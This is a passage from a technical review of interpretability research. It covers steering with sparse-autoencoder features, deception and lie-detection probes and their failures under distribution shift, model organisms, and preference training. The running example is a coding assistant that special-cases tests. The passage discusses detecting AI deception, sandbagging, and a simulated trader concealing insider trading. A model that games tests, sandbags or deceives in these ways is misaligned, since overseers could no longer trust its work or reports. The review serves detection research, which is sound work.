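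One of their examples, a feature in layer 8, activates most strongly on forms of the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. At high steering strength, the model repeatedly writes "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature, in layer 22, has "hair" as its top token, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it makes the model continue "She saw a" with a sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess.

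Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. In the first half of each model, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. Few features scored high on both. This is probably because the input score compares the feature's listed tokens with the current token, while the output score compares them with the next token, and ordinary text seldom repeats a token immediately. Those that did score high on both often produced a word that commonly follows the top listed one. For example, steering with a "contact" feature filled the text with "lenses".

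Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens in a 20-token continuation from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Keeping random sets of the same size made no real difference. The test is partly circular because the output score and the outcome use the same list of tokens.

This score is a poor fit for special-casing, which has no natural list of 20 tokens and cannot occur after "In my experience,". A developer could adapt the score by running the model on coding tasks and measuring how much each feature changes the probability of the first token that differs between the two patches.

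### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark on which contrastive covariance steering did well, is a more independent test. It compares detection and steering on the same concepts, using 500 for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. It takes these concepts from automatically written descriptions of SAE features. Methods that needed training data received 144 examples per concept, half of them containing the concept.

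For steering, the model answers ten instructions at 14 different strengths. Five instructions serve to choose the strength and the other five count towards the result. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($c$), how well it relates to the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it is ($f$). The answer's score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

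which is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Choosing the SAE feature by AUROC greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but its direction steered less than half as well. Wu and colleagues' method, ReFT-r1, trains a single vector for both detection and steering. It trains the vector partly to make the model more likely to write the example texts when the vector is added, and this vector steered far better than the other directions.

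A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 on detection, so recognising these concepts required little knowledge of the model's internals. The training examples are also confounded because GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept, while the model under study wrote those without it. Some features with a high AUROC may therefore have detected which model wrote the text.

### How much did filtering improve SAE steering?

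Arad and colleagues argued that SAEs had done badly because many of the features had little effect on the output. They repeated the steering test on Gemma 2 9B and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, published by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, repeated with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
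| ReFT-r1, published | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, published | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filtered scores are 2.9 times as high as the published SAE scores at layer 20 and 3.4 times as high at layer 31. But the filter alone raised the scores by a factor of only 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the increase comes from differences between the two experiments, since even the unfiltered features scored higher in the repetition than in the published results.

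Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain this. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rate the answers, and they also averaged the ratings differently. *AxBench* takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averages the results, while Arad and colleagues first average each rating over the five answers and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer includes the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another does the reverse, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. Both have a harmonic mean of 0, so the *AxBench* method gives 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first can never give a lower score than the *AxBench* method.

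The filter also changes which concepts are scored, because it drops a concept whose assigned feature has a low output score rather than looking for a better feature. The published scores for ReFT-r1 and prompting cover all the concepts, including the dropped ones, so the filtered SAE features may have been tested on an easier set. The output score still looks useful for predicting which SAE features will steer, but the lead over ReFT-r1 at layer 31 doesn't come from a like-for-like comparison.

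### What changed in the May 2026 reply?

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions with labels that people had written. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each post and each SAE feature, they measured the share of tokens on which the feature fired, and they treated the post as a positive prediction if this share exceeded a threshold. They then matched features to tags with a calibrated F1 score,

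$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)},$$

where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count true positives, false positives and false negatives, $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a number the researchers choose. They set it to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, each false positive then counts about ten times as much as a false negative, so the score strongly favours features that rarely fire on other topics.

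Jørgensen and Hansen discarded tags with few posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best matches in each forum. To steer, they fixed the feature at a constant value and added back the SAE's reconstruction error. They chose the strength separately for each feature. They present this last step as a change from *AxBench*, but Wu and colleagues report that they too chose the best strength for each concept.

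On several forums, the selected features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as the published score for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small additions to a model's weights. Prompting still worked better, so the full title's claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" is true only for some baselines. The same approach did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

The 50 best matches are also the topics that the SAE represents best, whereas *AxBench* tests every method on a fixed list of concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels, which suggests that they were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen respond that the new labels nearly closed the gap between features and prompting on the rating for including the concept, while the old labels did not. An answer can still rate highly for including the concept and be useless. For example, the model steered with a "China" feature recommended the Forbidden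 City to a user who asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama.

Dropping the output-score filter made steering only modestly worse. Most features selected for firing on posts about a topic therefore also pushed the model towards that topic, unlike the features that *AxBench* chose by AUROC. This may be because the posts with and without a tag came from the same forum, so features could not separate them by source. The strict penalty on false positives may also have helped.

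### Superposition and feature splitting

A direction that detects one behaviour well can also change others when a researcher steers along it, because directions for different concepts can overlap. They can't all be perpendicular when a network stores more concepts than a layer has neurons, which is called superposition. For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. It can hold three at angles of 120 degrees, but each pair then has a cosine of −0.5, so a concept with strength 1 also produces a reading of −0.5 on each of the other two. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 in size, so a push of 10 along one changes the reading on the other by about 0.2. If their cosine is 0.5, the same push changes the reading by 5.

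SAEs are meant to recover the separate directions, but their training can divide one concept among several features, which is called feature splitting. The training penalises active features, so using one feature for "special-casing" and another for "year" incurs a larger penalty than using a single feature for "special-casing a year". An SAE with enough features can learn a separate one for every common combination.

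Splitting makes a ranking misleading because most scores depend on how often a feature is active. Suppose a general feature would fire on 90% of special cases and on no repairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.95. If the SAE instead has 18 specific features, each firing on a different 5% of special cases and on no repairs, each has an AUROC of only 0.525. A feature for patch length with a $d'$ of 1 has an AUROC of 0.76 and ranks above all of them. Yet the decoder columns of the 18 features may point in nearly the same direction as the general feature's would, so adding any one of them to the activations could be just as effective, however rarely its feature fires in the examples.

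### Adding similar features

In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) tested whether rankings find the best features for steering. They ranked SAE features by mean difference, by difference in firing frequency, by a combination of those two, and by mutual information. They then steered with the top $k$ features together on three tasks: conflicts between a prompt and the model's stored knowledge, sentiment, and avoiding toxic text.

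As $k$ grew from 100 to 1,500, success usually rose at first and then stayed flat or fell, and it did not rise steadily under any ranking. A second test used 32 feature sets, each combining the top 50 features with another 50 drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of these sets did better than the top 100. This shows that the top 100 is not the best possible set, but it is weak evidence against the ranking, because about half of each random draw came from the top 100 and the best of 32 attempts will often beat a single set by luck.

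Their remedy goes through the ranking from the top. It selects each feature in turn and adds those with the most similar decoder directions from a larger pool of high-ranked candidates, until it has $k$ features in total. It multiplies the strength of each added feature by its cosine with the most similar core feature, so that close neighbours count for more. The gains were uneven, as the success rates below show.

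| Model and task | Ranking | Top $k$ | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, toxicity | Mean difference | 80.80% | 85.30% |
| Gemma 2 2B, toxicity | Mutual information | 71.27% | 75.48% |
| Gemma 2 2B, toxicity | Mean difference | 73.77% | 73.79% |
| Gemma 3 12B, sentiment | Mean difference | 60.82% | 63.57% |
| Gemma 3 12B, sentiment | Mutual information | 67.18% | 67.01% |

On the two smaller models, the neighbours did better in all 24 comparisons, but by less than one percentage point in nine of them. The mean-difference ranking on Gemma 2 2B gained 0.02 points on toxicity in the main comparison and 1.65 points in a separate one, so small differences here are weak evidence.

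Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to recovering split features. Some of their examples fit this, such as a feature for strong anger whose neighbours respond to profanity and negative emotion, though the cosines between their decoder directions are only about 0.2. The closest pair in their examples, with a cosine of 0.54, is a feature for differing values in relationships and one for women's health at work. Features with similar decoder directions therefore don't always have similar meanings, at least judging by their automatic descriptions.

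Their baselines also complicate the result from *AxBench* that probe directions steer badly. On Gemma 2 2B, a probe direction was far less effective than the difference of means on two of the three tasks, but on Llama 2 7B it was more effective on all three.

### Training an SAE to match the classes

The methods above search for a concept's features in an SAE that is already trained. *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the class labels during training. Alongside the encoder and decoder, its SAE learns a table $M$ with a row for each feature and a column for each class. Each entry $M_{ic}$, between 0 and 1, gives the strength of the link between feature $i$ and class $c$. The sum of all entries is fixed, so one link can grow only if others shrink.

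For an example $x$ of class $c$, the agreement score is

$$s_c(x) = \sum_i \pi_i(x)\,M_{ic},$$

where $\pi_i(x)$ is feature $i$'s share of the features selected for that example. If four features are active with equal shares and three of them are fully linked to special-casing, the score is 0.75. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and a higher agreement score for the correct class than for the others. This adjusts the table to fit the active features, and it also changes the encoder so that the features linked to a class become active on its examples.

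Stępień and colleagues tested this on the numerical representations that CLIP, an image model, produces for photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. The learned links largely held on new photographs. The average cosine similarity between the learned table and one computed from the new data was 0.82 to 0.85, compared with 0.56 for the best ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE). But the main version of their method reconstructed the representations less accurately, explaining 93.4% of the variance, compared with 97.3% for an ordinary SAE with the same sparsity rule.

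They also removed a class's features and checked whether a probe for that class failed while probes for other classes kept working. With 20 features removed, the three versions of ClasSAE scored between 0.01 and 0.08, while several ordinary SAEs scored above 0.4. With 600 removed, the three versions scored 0.47 to 0.52, and no ordinary SAE exceeded 0.43. The labels made the classes easier to separate but spread each class over hundreds of features, which would not suit a developer who wants a single special-casing feature. The test measured probes rather than a model's behaviour, and the training does not protect against confounds.

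### Better-separated behaviours are easier to steer

How well a feature separates two behaviours is some evidence of how well it controls them. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun compared 36 datasets, each for a different behaviour, and found that separation along the steering direction, measured by $d'$, predicts how well steering works.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a researcher steers by the full distance between the two class means. If $d'$ is 0.3, this moves an average repair by only 0.3 standard deviations, to about the 62nd percentile of repairs, where it still looks like an ordinary repair. If $d'$ is 3, steering by the full distance moves it beyond 99.8% of repairs and into the middle of the special cases. With a low $d'$, a comparable effect would require a step many times the distance between the means, which could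 also damage the text.

This result compares different behaviours, each with its own direction, so it doesn't show that the direction with the highest $d'$ is the best one for a given behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker's experiments on detection and steering showed that it often isn't.

### Gradients for steering, activations for detection

Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, compared several ways of building a direction for the same concept, using 15 tasks and ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. In a task about gender, for example, a sentence continues with either "she" or "he".

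Contrastive activation addition averages the difference between the activations at the two words. The main alternative uses gradients. For each possible next word $y$, the researchers compute the gradient of the loss $-\log p(y)$ with respect to the activation just before that word, and subtract one gradient from the other:

$$\nabla_h[-\log p(\text{she})] - \nabla_h[-\log p(\text{he})] = -\nabla_h \log\frac{p(\text{she})}{p(\text{he})}.$$

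Apart from its sign, this is the gradient $g$ from the beginning of the section, with "she" and "he" in place of the two patches. Averaging it over many sentences gives a direction. In a given sentence, a small step along that sentence's gradient changes the log-odds at least as much as any other step of the same length, because $g \cdot v$ is largest when $v$ points the same way as $g$. In the toy model with $g = (0.8, 0, -0.6)$, steering along $g$ changes the output, while steering along the difference of means has no effect. But both leap-year activations have a projection of 2.6 onto this $g$, so projecting onto it doesn't separate them.

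In the experiments too, contrastive activation addition was best at detection, while gradient methods were best at changing the probability of the target word. Directions from activation gradients changed it about twice as much as contrastive activation addition did. Editing the model's weights using gradients with respect to those weights had the largest effect. SAE features had the smallest, changing the probability by an average of 5 percentage points.

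Part of the difference comes from where the researchers measured the activations. The two sentences are identical until "she" or "he", so their activations before that word are identical too. Contrastive activation addition therefore has to use the activations at the word itself, although steering has to act before it. SAE features can be chosen from the earlier position, but this raised their average effect only from 5 to 7.5 points, so position is probably not the whole explanation. Drechsel and Herbold also chose the layer by detection performance, which may have disadvantaged some methods in steering. Without layer selection, most of the advantage of activation gradients disappeared.

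The same method could contrast a special case with a repair at the first token where they differ. This would find a direction at a point where the two runs still have identical activations. However, Drechsel and Herbold measured effects only on the target word, not on longer texts. A direction that makes the special case's token less likely at that point might only change how the patch begins, and the model could still special-case 1900 a few lines later.

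Their result is compatible with Braun's. Braun's $d'$ helps to predict which behaviours will respond to steering, while Drechsel and Herbold compare directions for a single behaviour and show that the one that detects it best need not be the one that changes it most. A developer who finds a high $d'$ for special-casing has a reason to try steering. To choose between candidate directions, the developer should have the model write complete patches while steered along each one, and along random directions of the same size, and count how many patches still special-case the tests.

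## Do the selected features still work in new situations?

A detector for special-casing has to work on code its developers have never seen. They may build it from short Python functions and then run it on a large Java project, where the activations differ for many reasons unrelated to cheating. Such a change between training and use is a distribution shift.

The best evidence on how well detectors work under such shifts comes from probes for lying and deception. Lies are a useful test case because a false answer can read exactly like a true one. Four studies from 2026 changed the topic, style or role without anyone trying to fool the probe.

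### What counts as a lie?

A common definition, which goes back to the philosopher Don Fallis, is that lying means stating something you believe to be false. Deception is broader and includes evasive answers and true statements that leave out something important. Role-play fits neither definition neatly. Suppose a user tells a model to play an astronomer who follows Ptolemy, then asks whether the Earth travels around the Sun once a year. The model answers no, which the astronomer would sincerely believe, but it answers yes when it isn't playing a role.

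*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts this answer as a lie. It defines lying relative to the model's default belief, which is what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie. The paper argues that the user reads the same falsehood whatever the reason for it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) instead treats alarms on harmless fiction and role-play as mistakes.

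The other two studies label answers differently. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, calls an answer deceptive if the system prompt told the model to give a false one. In the main dataset, 29% to 41% of these "deceptive" answers were correct, and the probe flagged them just as reliably as the false ones, so it was detecting the instruction. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, had GPT-4o label each answer and dropped the ambiguous ones.

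A probe can therefore score badly on a new dataset because the definition has changed, even if the feature it uses still works.

### New kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues started from a probe that other researchers published in 2025. The model reads the same factual statement after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and after one to pretend to be a deceptive person, and the probe contrasts the two. Natarajan's team varied four choices in this method, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, and calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained.

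| Choice | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% |
| Layer | 2.7% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% |
| Tokens to average over | 0.6% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% |

On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect the intention to deceive rather than the content of the statement. But the facts could hardly have mattered much, because each one appears on both sides of the contrast and largely cancels out. The percentages also depend on how varied the options were, and the scores came from samples of only three test sets.

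They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original instruction pair | 0.689 |
| Best single pair for all datasets | 0.721 |
| Best pair for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 0.797 |

A universal probe raised the AUROC by 0.032, while matching probes to datasets raised it by 0.108. The largest gain was on questions where the model is under pressure to lie about facts it knows. A pair about giving convenient but inaccurate answers raised the AUROC there from 0.374 to 0.697. For sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), a pair about concealment raised it from 0.518 to 0.657. On a game in which the model has to convince the user of a falsehood, the original pair already reached 0.984.

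Knowing the kind of deception helps a developer choose a probe in advance, but less reliably than the hindsight figure suggests. The smallest dataset has 27 honest and 27 deceptive answers, so an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.07, and the best of 16 probes can come first partly by luck. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe beat the original one in 12 cases but was among the top three in only 8.

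Kumar found much larger failures when moving probes between three datasets. These are the results for Gemma 3 27B.

| Training data | Test: instructed answers | Test: role-play | Test: contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers under honest or deceptive instructions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play that requires deception | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Answers that contradict the model's estimated belief | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

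Kumar checked whether the probes were simply reading the wrong layer for the new data. Retraining them at the best layer for the test data gave an average cross-dataset AUROC of 0.574, compared with 0.602 at the original layers. The 0.602 figure should equal the average of the six cross-dataset results above, but that average is 0.42, and Kumar does not explain the discrepancy.

The first probe had an AUROC of 0.15, meaning it ranked most deceptive answers below most honest ones. It had evidently learned something that correlates with deception in one dataset and with honesty in the other.

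### New roles

Von Klinski and colleagues looked for properties that could reverse a probe in this way. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B 15 personas who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Each model answered 1,486 questions twice, once as the default assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 answers across the three models.

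In this form, a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt, because all the false answers follow a persona prompt and all the true ones follow the assistant prompt. A second version therefore places both answers after the persona prompt. Three further tests separate truth from other properties:

- **Likelihood:** a series of examples rewards wrong answers, so the model comes to expect another wrong answer.
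- **Persona's belief:** the prompt describes Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to disagree with her.
- **Compliance:** the prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The wrong answer has them, and the right answer has round brackets.

They tested eight earlier probes and a version of one of them that they had adapted to chat conversations. The table shows AUROCs on Llama for four of the earlier probes, the adapted version (fifth row) and a new probe.

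| Training contrast | Separate prompts | Persona prompt for both | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instruction, same facts | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Stories with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| True or false answer, same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
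| True or false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first row uses essentially the same contrast as the original probe in Natarajan and colleagues' comparison. Only one of the earlier probes scored above 0.5 on compliance, and it scored 0.196 on the role-play answers with separate prompts, ranking them almost backwards.

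Most of these probes evidently treat obedience as a sign of honesty. In ordinary training data, the true answer is usually also the one the model is supposed to give. Let $t$ be 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and let $c$ be 2 for an answer that follows instructions and −2 for one that doesn't. If the two always agree, the max-margin classifier minimises $w_t^2 + w_c^2$ subject to

$$w_t + 2w_c \ge 1,$$

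which gives weights of 0.2 on truth and 0.4 on compliance. A true answer that breaks an instruction then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and a false answer that obeys scores 0.6. The AUROC on such examples is 0.

The new probe's extra training examples break this link. One prompt contains an instruction to always answer "no", followed by a question about whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both replies and label "yes" as honest. In the toy calculation, these examples add the constraint $w_t - 2w_c \ge 1$. The smallest weights that satisfy both constraints are (1, 0), so the classifier ignores compliance.

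The perfect scores on the three special tests are weak evidence because the researchers designed the training data with these confounds in mind. The role-play results are more convincing because the probe was trained only on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. A version trained only on cities and Spanish words did just as well (0.981 and 0.975). Leaving out chemical elements entirely is a stronger test than keeping them only in the forced-answer questions would be.

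The new probe can still perform worse on new roles. On Gemma 3, its AUROC for the wizard fell to 0.693 when both answers followed the persona prompt. It did worst on fictional characters on all three models. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that facts about well-known fictional worlds may be entangled with facts about the real one.

Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three special tests but only 0.171 when both role-play answers followed the persona prompt. Placing answers after a prompt that did not produce them isn't enough to explain such failures, because the same method reached 0.991 on Llama when both answers followed the assistant prompt.

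This may also explain a mistake that Natarajan and colleagues describe. A model playing a Boeing spokesperson is asked whether the company knew of software faults before two crashes. It answers truthfully, but the original probe classifies the answer as deceptive, perhaps because a loyal spokesperson would have denied that the company knew.

### New styles

Kumar also tested probes on answers in eight styles, such as pirate speech, formal academic prose and sarcasm. The probes were trained on neutral answers to factual questions, where their AUROCs were at least 0.998. Their average AUROC across the eight styles fell to 0.652 for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B. According to Kumar, the scores declined in the larger models because those models follow the style instructions more faithfully, which would overwrite the small differences in wording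 that the probes had learned.

In a second experiment, Kumar added pirate, formal, robotic and poetic answers to the training data and tested on the other four styles. The table shows average AUROCs on those four.

| Probe | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, neutral training | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Second experiment, neutral training | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Second experiment, four added styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

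The added styles account for only a small part of the recovery, although Kumar concludes that training on narrow data caused the collapse and that varied data fixes it. For the 27B model, adding the styles raised the AUROC by 0.062, while the AUROC rose by 0.436 between the two neutral probes. Kumar attributes the difference between those probes to the second experiment reading layer 34 instead of layer 27. Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of layer explained very little, but they compared only three layers and did not restyle the answers.

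A developer who chooses the layer using neutral examples can pick one that fails in other situations, even if several layers look equally good. The remedy is to include varied examples when choosing the layer as well as when training the probe.

### Choosing the components that transfer

Yoo and Skapars asked whether a probe fails because the activations lack the useful information or because training gives weight to the wrong parts of them. They trained on layer 15 activations from Llama 3.1 8B for 231 answers in role-play scenarios, keeping the first 100 principal components (the same uncorrelated axes that whitening uses). They tested on reports by a simulated trader who may have used inside information, the trader's answers when asked to confirm that it hadn't, and examples of sandbagging.

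| Probe | Trading report | Trading denial | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Trained on the test domain, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

The 100 components contain enough information to separate the classes in every dataset. To find the components that transfer, Yoo and Skapars used greedy selection. At each step, they added the component that most improved the AUROC on the new dataset, although the probe's weights still came only from the role-play examples. They selected between 8 and 15 components on average. The AUROCs were 0.929 for trading reports and 0.832 for sandbagging, close to those of the probes trained on the test domain.

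The search used labels from the new dataset, so its result is an upper limit and the search is not a practical method. A developer with those labels could train a new probe instead. The search can also succeed without a shared feature for deception. Suppose that 30 components each separate the new classes with a $d'$ of 0.4 and independent noise. A probe that weights all 30 correctly has an AUROC of about 0.94. If role-play training gave their weights random signs, about 15 would be correct by chance, and a search that kept only those would still reach about 0.86. Repeating the search with shuffled role-play labels would show how much of the real result is due to chance.

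Yoo and Skapars also tried to choose components without using labels from the new datasets. For each component, GPT-5-mini read the 8 role-play examples with the highest values and the 8 with the lowest, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6 in either of two runs, and 19 scored 6 in both. One of the 19 contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details.

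| Components | Trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| No selection, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |

Selecting features by their descriptions closed 78% of the gap for trading reports but only 25% for sandbagging. The trading denials left too little room for improvement to be informative. The gain on trading reports is better evidence of a shared feature than the greedy search result, because the new labels weren't used to choose the features. However, it comes from only one training dataset and one model.

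Statistical rankings did worse. Keeping the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe worked about as well as using all activations. Ranking components by their weights in a probe trained on the new domain worked for trading reports but gave below-chance results for sandbagging. A component can separate the classes in both datasets and still make the probe less accurate if the difference between the classes is reversed in the second dataset.

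### One feature or several?

These failures fit two explanations. There may be one feature for deception that training misses in favour of a confound, or there may be several features for different kinds of deception and none that covers them all. How well a single probe performs doesn't settle the matter. Suppose $K$ kinds of deception each have their own feature, the features are perpendicular, and each has a discriminability index of $d'$. A direction that gives them equal weight separates any one kind with

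$$d'_{\text{shared}} = \frac{d'}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

With a $d'$ of 3, a separate detector for each kind has an AUROC of 0.98. A single direction used to detect 2 kinds has an AUROC of 0.93, and one used to detect 16 kinds has an AUROC of 0.70. A probe can therefore work moderately well on every kind even if the kinds have nothing in common.

Kumar rejects the idea of a single direction partly because a probe on the first principal component scored only 0.61 to 0.80 on the factual questions, while a probe on five components always scored above 0.90. But the first principal component is the direction with the most variance, not the one that best separates the classes. A linear probe on all the activations also projects onto a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998 on the same questions. The probes' failure to transfer between datasets is better evidence for several features, although a probe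 that had learned a confound would fail in the same way.

The evidence suggests that false statements about well-known facts share a feature that ordinary training misses. Von Klinski and colleagues changed the training examples and obtained a single direction that works across most personas and three models. They didn't test concealment or sandbagging, where a model can deceive without stating anything false. Kumar's results with added styles also suggest a shared feature, but it may represent the instruction to deceive.

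Natarajan and colleagues argue for several features, and their results suggest fewer than 16. Their 16 probes for kinds of deception fell into four groups by how similarly they scored the answers. In the most closely correlated group, the probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and three other kinds had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may partly detect a general intention to deceive. Yoo and Skapars's greedy searches found no component that was useful for all three datasets, though the selected components can change between samples even when the underlying signal is the same.

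A more direct test would train one probe on several kinds of deception and test it on a kind left out of training. Kumar does this with styles, but none of the four studies does it with kinds of deception. For special-casing, the developer could train the probe on hard-coded answers and edited tests, then evaluate it on patches that redefine the equality operator. If adding more kinds to the training data keeps improving detection of the one left out, it is more likely that the kinds share a feature.

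If there are several features, the developer needs several detectors, as Natarajan and colleagues suggest. But with 16 independent detectors that each flag 1% of honest patches, about 15% of honest patches would trigger at least one alarm. To keep the total at 1%, the developer must set a much stricter threshold for each detector, which then misses more special cases.

### Test models that are too easy

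Researchers can also train a model, called a model organism, to have a hidden behaviour and check whether their tools find it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, July 2026) showed that the result depends heavily on how the researchers trained the model.

They used seven training methods to give 61 models, each with about a billion parameters, one of three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in conversations about the military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Differences in detection should therefore come mainly from how each model learned the behaviour.

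One of the tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average, it helped identify the right behaviour 41.1% of the time for the directly trained models. Szablewski and colleagues then used these models as teachers and trained different base models on their answers, a process called distillation. For these students, the success rate was only 16.3%, although they showed the behaviour about as often as their teachers.

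Success also depended on how the teacher was trained. It averaged 28.9% for students of teachers trained on example conversations and 5.6% for students of teachers trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Changing the source of the training data also changed the results for the same behaviour, while reordering the data made little difference. No training method was consistently the easiest to detect across behaviours, tools and base models.

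Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the text used for direct training may leave the model with an unnatural style that makes the behaviour easier to find. A student model trained on its teacher's ordinary answers would not inherit that style. If they are right, a tool can succeed on a test model by detecting traces of the training text, which is another confound.

They did not test deception probes, and their models were small, so we don't know how large the effect would be on a special-casing detector. But a developer who tests the detector on a coding model trained to special-case faces the same problem. Using several test models, including distilled ones, would give a better estimate than using one, if they all special-case about equally often.

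## Can contrastive examples and selected features be used to train the model?

A developer can fine-tune a coding assistant to imitate only the repair in each contrastive pair. Preference training also uses the special case, and teaches the model to make the repair more likely relative to it.

### Preference losses on near-identical pairs

Rafailov and colleagues introduced the best-known form of preference training, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in 2023. Let $y^+$ be the preferred answer to a prompt $x$, here the repair, and $y^-$ the other answer. The gap between them is

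$$\Delta_\theta = \ln \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \ln \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$. The loss for one pair is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}.$$

$\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same gap in a copy of the model frozen before training, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss falls as the trained model's gap grows.

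The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. If the two patches share their first $m$ tokens, the first $m$ terms are the same on both sides and cancel:

$$\Delta_\theta = \sum_{k>m} \ln \pi_\theta(y^+_k \mid x, y^+_{<k}) - \sum_{k>m} \ln \pi_\theta(y^-_k \mid x, y^-_{<k}).$$

The training signal therefore starts at the token where the patches diverge. Later tokens contribute to the signal even if both patches end with the same line, because the model predicts that line after different text. Imitation, by contrast, also trains on the shared opening, which contains no information about special-casing.

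The drawback is that the loss depends only on the gap. Suppose that after the shared opening the model starts a repair with probability 0.6, a special case with probability 0.3 and something else with probability 0.1, and that the rest of each patch is certain. With $\beta = 1$, the loss before training is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If training changes the three probabilities to 0.3, 0.01 and 0.69, the loss falls to 0.06, although the model now writes the repair half as often. The shared opening can also become less likely without affecting the loss.

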